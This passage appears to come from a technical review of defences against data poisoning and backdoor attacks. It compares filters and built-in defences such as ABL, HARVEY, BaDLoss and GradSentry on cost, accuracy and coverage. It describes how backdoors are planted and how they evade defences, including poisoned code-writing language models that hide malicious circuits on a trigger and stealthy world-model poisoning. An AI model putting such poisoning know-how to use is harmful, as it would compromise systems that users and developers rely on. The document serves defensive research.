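In tests with the BadNets attack, poisoned models lost 9.4 points under ABL and the twins lost 33.2. With a 5% chance of poisoning, the expected loss is 32 points. Across several attacks, Xu and colleagues count 41 of 50 twins as destroyed by ABL. A likely reason is that ABL unlearns some images even when all of them are clean.

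Li and colleagues reported that ABL lost only 0.7 points on clean data, so the size of the loss may depend on the network or on BackdoorBench's version of the method. Developers should therefore test ABL on trusted data before relying on either figure. HARVEY lost 0.1 points on clean CIFAR-10 with ResNet18.

The other seven defences in these tests repair a finished model. Six of them always change the model, and the twins lost between 0.1 and 5.7 points as a result. The seventh, Neural Cleanse, repairs a model only if its detector finds a backdoor. The detector raised a false alarm on 5 of 11 twins, and the repairs lowered their scores by an average of 2.7 points.

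Some papers report that a defence improves accuracy, which would make its overhead negative. Xu and colleagues traced some of these gains to under-trained baseline models. For three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks, the settings schedule the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) for epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so the cut never happens. Any defence that includes further training can then improve the model, even if it has no backdoor.

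Three repair methods raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points on twins for one of these attacks, WaNet. With a corrected training schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues read 48 defence papers in full and found that two based a claim of no accuracy loss on these under-trained models.

### New data, human review and predictions

A fuller comparison needs more terms, and all of them have to be in money, because an hour of somebody's time costs more than an hour on a graphics card. The pipeline is cheaper when

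S + bs + H + K·A₁ < K[(m − 1)T + A₂] + Qq.

Here b is the number of later batches of data, s is the cost of filtering each batch, and H is the cost of human review. A₁ is the value of the accuracy the model loses with the filter, and A₂ is the value of the accuracy it loses with the built-in defence. Both include losses from discarding good data. Q is the number of predictions, and q is the extra cost per prediction with the built-in defence.

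The amount of computation needed to filter a new batch of data depends on how the filter works. GradSentry scores each example separately, so the developer only has to score the new ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, resetting the threshold afterwards takes negligible time. Filters that cluster examples have to compare them with one another, and these comparisons become the largest part of the computation as the dataset grows. Clustering each new batch separately would take less computation, but it can fail if the batch has too few examples.

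A filter that needs a training run has to repeat it whenever the data changes. If the developer trains only one model on each version of the dataset, K is always 1, and HARVEY always adds slightly less time than the filter (0.43 hours compared with 0.52).

Checking flagged examples by hand can cost far more than the computing. At five seconds each, checking the 3,750 images that spectral signatures flags on CIFAR-10 would take 5.2 hours, ten times as long as the extra training run. Even if an hour of labour cost no more than an hour of computing, the filter with review would be cheaper than HARVEY only from the fourteenth run, and cheaper than ABL only from the 144th. Developers can avoid the cost of review by discarding everything the filter flags, but they lose more good data.

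Defences other than filters can also need human checking, and less checking may reduce accuracy. Xu and colleagues tested fine-pruning, which removes parts of a trained network and retrains the rest. It lowered the accuracy of clean models by 3.8 points when the developer had verified 1% of the training data, and by 0.3 points when the developer had verified all of it.

*Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes a particularly wasteful filter, which used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to flag examples in which the question, a model's written reasoning and the answer didn't fit together. The filter wrongly flagged 43.9% of the clean examples for removal, because flawed or meandering reasoning is common in useful data.

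Each call took about 45 seconds, roughly 900 to 2,250 times as long as GradSentry needs per example. Checking 50,000 examples one after another would take 26 days. A built-in defence could save a lot of time compared with this filter, but so could a faster filter.

Filters can also waste clean data in forecasting. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict many related measurements at once, such as readings from a network of traffic sensors. The attacks usually altered only 30% of these measurements, so a filter that rejects the whole time window also discards the 70% that are sound. TimeGuard, the paper's built-in defence, accepts or rejects each measurement separately during training. When the researchers made it accept or reject whole windows instead, it no longer worked.

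A defence can save time in training but lose it again when the model makes predictions. In Wang and Feizi's tests, a vote among 16 models took 2.4 hours less to train than a single network but an extra 1.3 milliseconds to classify each image. The extra time would cancel out the saving after about 6.7 million predictions.

Checking inputs for triggers at prediction time is an alternative to both kinds of defence, but it can be even slower. Nguyen and colleagues tested three checks on the traffic data. Processing 200 inputs took between 10 and 278 seconds with a check, compared with 2.5 seconds without one, and none of the checks detected triggers much better than chance. For language models, *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* describes an earlier check that detects 80% to 90% of backdoors but makes two extra calls for every query, which triples the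 cost and the waiting time.

### Where built-in defences put their costs

The table groups the built-in defences by their main overhead. The figures come from different tests, so they indicate what kind of overhead to expect rather than which defence is best.

| Main cost | Defence | Size of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | HARVEY | 1.8 times ordinary training |
| | D-ST | 3.4 times |
| | Training against simulated poison | About 16 times |
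| | DBD | 37 times |
| Accuracy | CBD | 4 points |
| | ABL | 5 points, or far more on clean data in one test |
| | DP-SGD at its highest noise level | 22 points |
| Prediction time | DPA with 16 models | Nearly 6 times slower, with a large loss of accuracy |
| Prior knowledge | Inoculation prompting, activation steering, reward shaping | The developer must know which behaviour to block |
| | Dummy backdoor | The developer must know the attacker's goal |

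Prior knowledge is easy to overlook because it adds no training time. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the main version of inoculation prompting used three prompts written in advance for one trait. Writing them takes minutes, but the developer has to know the trait first. A filter can need the same knowledge, and the one Bhalla and colleagues tested did.

Low overhead is also no use if the defence doesn't work. On the traffic data, Nguyen and colleagues found that ABL took 35% less time than ordinary training, which would give it a lower overhead than any filter. But against the strongest attack they tested there, the model's forecasts stayed almost as close to the attacker's chosen pattern with ABL as with no defence, and spectral signatures did little better.

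The defences that did help took longer than ordinary training. TimeGuard took 58% longer. PDB, the best of the earlier methods, took 44% longer, but it also needed a set of verified clean data and was less effective than TimeGuard.

### Measured energy use

Researchers usually report a defence's overhead in hours, if they report it at all. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, from August 2026, measured electricity instead, and the researchers knew of no earlier study that had done so for this kind of defence. They ran DPA on CIFAR-10 with one type of image network, on desktop computers, and didn't use data from a cellular network despite the paper's title.

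Training 500 models instead of 15 used over 200 watt-hours more electricity, an increase of just over 10%. The increase was small because DPA divides the same data among the models. Accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50%, so the developer would get little for the extra electricity. Varying the share of poisoned data from 5% to 40% had no clear effect on energy use. DPA processes poisoned and clean examples in the same way.

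The study gives no energy figure for training without a defence, so it doesn't show how much electricity DPA adds. It also doesn't measure a filter. The results can help a developer choose the number of models for DPA, but they don't show whether a built-in defence uses less energy than sanitisation.

### Pipelines that already exist

The calculations so far count the whole pipeline as overhead from defending against poison. But many developers already filter their data to remove duplicates, low-quality text, private information or material they can't legally use. A built-in defence does none of this, so these developers have to keep the pipeline whatever training method they choose.

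For these developers, S should include only the overhead of adding a poison check. This can be small if the check is as quick as GradSentry, or if the pipeline already computes something the check needs, such as CLIP representations. They also don't need to build a new system for collecting, storing and tracking the data. But their existing filters aren't a substitute for the check, as Graf and colleagues' results for web filters show.

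Whether a built-in defence saves anything therefore depends on the developer's situation as well as the method. For a developer with no pipeline who trains one image classifier a month, each on a new dataset the size of CIFAR-10, a filter that needs an extra training run would take 6.2 hours a year, HARVEY 5.2 and ABL 0.5. Both built-in defences save time here, but HARVEY saves only an hour a year, and ABL, which saves more, substantially reduces accuracy.

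Another developer already has a pipeline and trains 20 models on one dataset. Adding a check that takes 24% as long as a training run would add 0.12 hours in total, compared with 0.8 hours for ABL and 8.6 hours for HARVEY if the developer repeats it for every model. The claim is false in this case, even without counting ABL's lost accuracy.

The case for a built-in defence is strongest when filtering would remove most of the useful data, as in the inoculation experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Losing that data would matter far more than any difference in computing time.

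## Checking coverage and choosing a defence

Published results are only a rough guide to how well a defence will work elsewhere, because the researchers chose the attacks, the dataset and the settings. A developer can learn more by adding test poison to a copy of their own data, applying the defence and measuring how much of the poison or its effect remains.

### Naming the attacks that matter

The developer starts by writing down who could tamper with the data, what they would want and how much they could change. Suppose a shop trains a classifier on photographs that customers upload, and its own staff assign the labels. Outsiders can't mislabel anything, so the main threat is a clean-label attack. If each account can upload 20 photographs and an attacker could plausibly run 50 accounts, the attacker could plant 1,000 photographs. In a dataset of 200,000, that is a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

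The poisoning rate can change how easily models learn the poison. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* describes a faint noise pattern that is easier for models to learn at high rates but harder at low ones. ABL and HARVEY look for images that models learn quickly, so they might catch the attack at 10% and miss it at 0.5%.

A defence fails this check if nobody has tested it against any attack like those on the list. The developer must then run the missing test or pick another defence. HARVEY's main tests, for example, covered six backdoors but no targeted attack.

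### Attacks the defence wasn't tuned for

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't use it to tune a defence's settings. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) instead tuned each defence on models they had poisoned themselves with the BadNets attack. They chose the settings that most reduced the attack's success rate without lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points, then used the same settings against five other attacks.

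The defences they compared all repair a finished model with a small set of trusted images. With 500 trusted images from CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 13%. With the same settings, it cut the success rate of an attack with an optimised trigger only from 98% to 95%. A developer who had tested only BadNets would have badly overestimated the protection.

Lukas and Kerschbaum's own method fine-tunes the model to change its internal representations while keeping its weights close to their original values. It cut the success rate of all six attacks to 4% or less. These figures come from single runs, so small differences between methods mean little, but a gap as large as the one for Neural Cleanse shows a clear failure.

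### Attackers who know the defence

Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed a poisoning attack specifically to beat their own two defences, one that repairs poisoned models and one that detects them. The attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, even when 5% of the training data was available as trusted images, but the detector usually detected the poisoned models.

Many papers leave this test out. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* proposes a filter called BaDLoss and acknowledges that an informed attacker could try to evade it. The researchers argue that the attack would take too many training runs to be practical, which may be true for most attackers, but they didn't test whether it would work.

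A small company may not have anyone who can design an adaptive attack, but it can still work out what the defence assumes and include a test attack that violates that assumption. The defence fails the test if attack success rises sharply. It also fails if clean accuracy falls a lot, because an attacker might be satisfied with making the defence damage the model.

### Several attacks at once

Data collected from strangers may contain poison from more than one of them. The BaDLoss study tested this case by putting seven attacks into CIFAR-10 together, affecting about 8% of the images. Five attacks used wrong labels and two were clean-label attacks, and no image carried more than one trigger. The undefended model learnt all seven attacks to some degree and lost almost no accuracy on clean data.

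They compared BaDLoss with eight existing defences, five of which appear here. The first two columns give average attack success rates.

| Defence | One attack at a time | All seven together | Clean accuracy, all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 91.8% |
| Activation clustering | 66.3% | 83.2% | 91.8% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 90.8% |
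| ABL (altered) | 81.3% | 63.9% | 90.7% |
| CBD | 9.7% | 15.1% | 70.8% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 88.4% |

Spectral signatures reduced the success rate of one attack, which blends a dimple pattern into the image, to 1.9% when the attack was used alone. With the other six attacks present, it succeeded 99.8% of the time. On the traffic-sign photographs, Neural Cleanse held the average success rate to 9.7% for single attacks, but with all the attacks together it was 89.2%, the same as with no defence.

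Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is much easier to trigger than the median class. It fails when attackers have targeted many classes, because the median shifts and none of them stands out. Activation clustering has a similar problem when a class contains two kinds of poison, since it is designed for one poisoned cluster and one clean one.

The ABL figures aren't a fair test of the original method. The researchers found its unlearning stage unstable, so they instead deleted the 15% of images with the lowest loss and retrained. Li and colleagues had tried a similar approach without success.

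BaDLoss is a filter, not a built-in defence. The developer adds 250 trusted images to the training set, trains a model for 30 epochs and records the loss on every image after each epoch. Images whose losses follow an unusual path are suspect, whether the model learnt them unusually fast or slowly. Suppose a trusted image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs. An image learnt faster, with losses of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.0, is about 1.17 away in straight-line distance. So is an image learnt more slowly, with losses of 2.3, 2.0 and 1.4, which ABL would ignore because its loss is high. BaDLoss scores each image by its average log distance from the 50 nearest trusted images, discards the 40% with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

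If 8% of the images are poisoned, discarding 40% of the data removes at least 35% of the clean images, even if the filter catches all the poison. But discarding less is much less effective. In a separate set of runs, the average attack success rate was 60% after discarding 20% of the data, compared with 11% after discarding 40%. The method seems to work on larger datasets. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images and 0.28% of them poisoned, it cut the average success rate of five simultaneous attacks from 88.6% to 15.6%, and accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%.

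Testing attacks together doesn't replace testing them separately. On the traffic signs, BaDLoss did better against the combined attacks (10.3%) than against single ones (32.7%). An attack that looks weak alone can also be much stronger when combined with others. On an undefended traffic-sign model, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside other attacks.

### Clean data, running time and accuracy

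The developer should also run the defence on data they trust. The defence fails this test if accuracy falls noticeably or if it removes a lot of good data, as GraCeFul did when it discarded nearly half of a clean dataset.

An overall average can hide damage to small groups. On the traffic signs, BaDLoss discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest classes and 52.5% in the smallest. A developer who cares about rare classes needs to measure removal and accuracy for each class. The traffic sign data was poisoned, but the same check makes sense on clean data.

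Running time can be just as hard to predict from somebody else's results. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in every class, and each search took about as long as 20 epochs of training. That is about 200 epochs for CIFAR-10's ten classes and 860 for the 43 kinds of traffic sign. At the same rate, a dataset with 1,000 classes would need about 20,000 epochs.

Accuracy varies even on the same dataset. CBD lost about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 in Zhao and Wressnegger's tests and about 21 in the tests of simultaneous attacks, which used a larger network and different training settings. On the traffic signs, its accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, depending on the attack.

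Setting limits before testing, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did with their two-point limit on lost accuracy, helps evaluators avoid accepting whatever accuracy loss or extra time the chosen defence brings. The time should include any runs needed to tune the defence. The break-even calculation then shows whether the defence is worth repeating for every model.

### When a second defence helps

If no single defence passes every check, the developer can combine two. If each misses 20% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 4% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 20% still get through.

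Some evidence suggests that the right pair of defences could complement each other. Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that an attacker has to choose between staying undetected and surviving repair. They measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five BadNets images in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 69% and a detection score of 0.56. With 20 images, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, but the detection score rose to 0.80. More poison also made repair harder. Repairing a model poisoned with 10 images lowered accuracy by about one point, compared with nearly two points for 2,000 images.

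On CLIP, a much larger model, repair with trusted images amounting to 1% of the training data failed against most backdoors unless the researchers accepted a bigger loss of accuracy. The detector still reliably identified the poisoned models. None of the data-poisoning attacks tested was both hard to detect and hard to repair.

Their detector and repair method both work on a finished model, so applying the argument to a data filter extends their result. An attacker who plants only a little poison to get past the filter may leave a weaker backdoor for the second defence to remove. But 20 images were enough for an almost perfect attack, so the backdoor won't always be weak. The argument also fails if the filter can't recognise the poison however much there is, as with Phantom Transfer.

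*SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter and a second layer of defence on language models that write code for computer chips. The poison taught the models to hide a malicious circuit in the design when a request contained a trigger. One part of the filter examined the structure of each circuit, and the other chose a low-risk paraphrase of each training prompt. The second layer paraphrased users' requests before the fine-tuned model received them.

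| Defence | Attack success, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Attack success, CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 96% |
| Filter only | 91% | 94% |
| Paraphrasing requests only | 37% | 40% |
| Both | 33% | 37% |

(The figures for paraphrasing alone are probably a little low, since the results for the five types of chip design average 41% and 42%.)

The filter did very little by itself, even though its circuit classifier was trained on examples from the same collection as the poison. Rezakhani and colleagues don't report how much poison it removed, so it may have missed most of it or left just enough for the attack to work. Adding the filter to the paraphrasing helped somewhat, but not in every case. On one type of design, it raised the attack success rate for Qwen from 12% to 28%, though this is a difference of only about four prompts because the 125 test prompts were divided among five types.

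Paraphrasing provided most of the protection, but it runs whenever somebody uses the model, so it isn't a built-in defence. Even with both layers, about a third of the attacks succeeded.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes a more discouraging case. It concerns world models, which predict what will happen next so that a robot or other agent can plan its actions. The attacker knew the model's weights and poisoned up to 10% of the fine-tuning records. Hu, Sun and Zheng tried a defence at each of three stages.

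Before training, a detector compared each recorded outcome with the prediction of a clean model. It kept a running total of unusually large errors,

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + rₜ − κ),

where rₜ is the latest error minus the typical error, and κ is a small allowance for noise. If κ is 0.1 and the values of r are 0.3, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, the total goes from 0.2 to 0.4, back to 0.2 and up to 0.5. The detector flags a sequence if the total ever passes a threshold. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it caught 40% of the sequences poisoned by an aggressive version of the attack, with a false-positive rate of 6%. Against a stealthier version, it caught 8%, hardly more than the share of clean sequences it flagged.

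A trimmed method discarded the 20% of records with the largest prediction errors during training. This made the damage from poisoning worse on a simulated walking task. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poison caused the method to discard clean records instead of poisoned ones.

After training, the developer can monitor how well the model predicts real events. On the walking task, the attack raised the average prediction error only from 9.2% to 11.0%, which would be easy to overlook. On the pushing task, the error more than doubled, from 8.0% to 17.1%. The researchers didn't set an alarm threshold, so it isn't clear how often monitoring would catch the attack, and the agent might already have done harm before it was caught.

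The first two defences failed together because both looked for large prediction errors, which the stealthy attack avoided. A developer adding a second defence should therefore choose one that relies on a different sign of poisoning. Stealth reduced the attack's damage in these experiments, so even a detector that the attacker can evade may limit the harm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, also have legal duties under Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Their systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning.

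The article allows both a sanitisation pipeline and a built-in defence, because it doesn't specify whether these measures should act before, during or after training. But a built-in defence that never flags anything doesn't detect attacks or help anyone respond to them. A developer who relied on such a defence alone might have to explain why detection wasn't appropriate. The accuracy requirement also makes it harder to justify a defence that makes the model much less accurate.

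### Three choices

For a small image classifier retrained every week, HARVEY is a sensible first choice if the main threat is a backdoor, since it did best in the comparison of built-in defences. Because the data is new each week, the developer can't reuse a cleaned dataset, so a filter that needs its own training run would save no time. ABL would be faster, but saving a few minutes a week isn't worth its lower accuracy.

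The developer should first test HARVEY against several attacks at once, because its published results cover only one attack at a time. If a single error chosen by an attacker could do serious harm, the developer could use EPIC for HARVEY's final training run. The two defences rely on different signs of poisoning, but nobody has tested them together. EPIC also reduces accuracy, so the combination may be worthwhile only for high-stakes uses.

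**A company fine-tuning a language model on outside data** should start with a filter. GradSentry can score a few thousand examples in minutes, and the company has to filter only once, however many training settings it tries. It should also check how much GradSentry removes from trusted data of the same kind.

MB-Defense would be a reasonable addition because it doesn't need to identify the poisoned examples. The company can choose the number of planted triggers by adding a separate test backdoor, as a stand-in for the attacker's, and checking whether MB-Defense removes it. If users could trigger harmful actions, paraphrasing their requests might be worth the extra delay.

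Neither defence is likely to catch hidden preferences like those in Phantom Transfer, so the company should also limit the share of its data that comes from any one supplier. If most of the examples mix useful and unwanted behaviour, stratified inoculation becomes the better first choice.

**A laboratory pretraining on web text** should again start with a filter, mainly because it already has a pipeline and can't easily repeat the training run. None of the built-in defences described here has been shown to work at this scale, and even a small percentage increase in training time would be expensive. Removing comment sections when extracting text from web pages would block the poisoning route that Graf and colleagues studied and lose little usable text.

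Some poison will still get through, so the laboratory needs a second defence after pretraining. Instruction tuning on clean data may weaken the poison's effect, and a method such as MB-Defense could follow it. The laboratory can test the whole sequence on a small model first, since Souly and colleagues found that model size made little difference to the number of poisoned documents needed to create a backdoor. The laboratory would plant documents with a known trigger in the raw web data, count how many survive the filters and check whether the backdoor still works after the final stage of training. Since the filters may remove all the test documents, it should also train a model on data that includes them, to find out whether the second defence works when the first fails.
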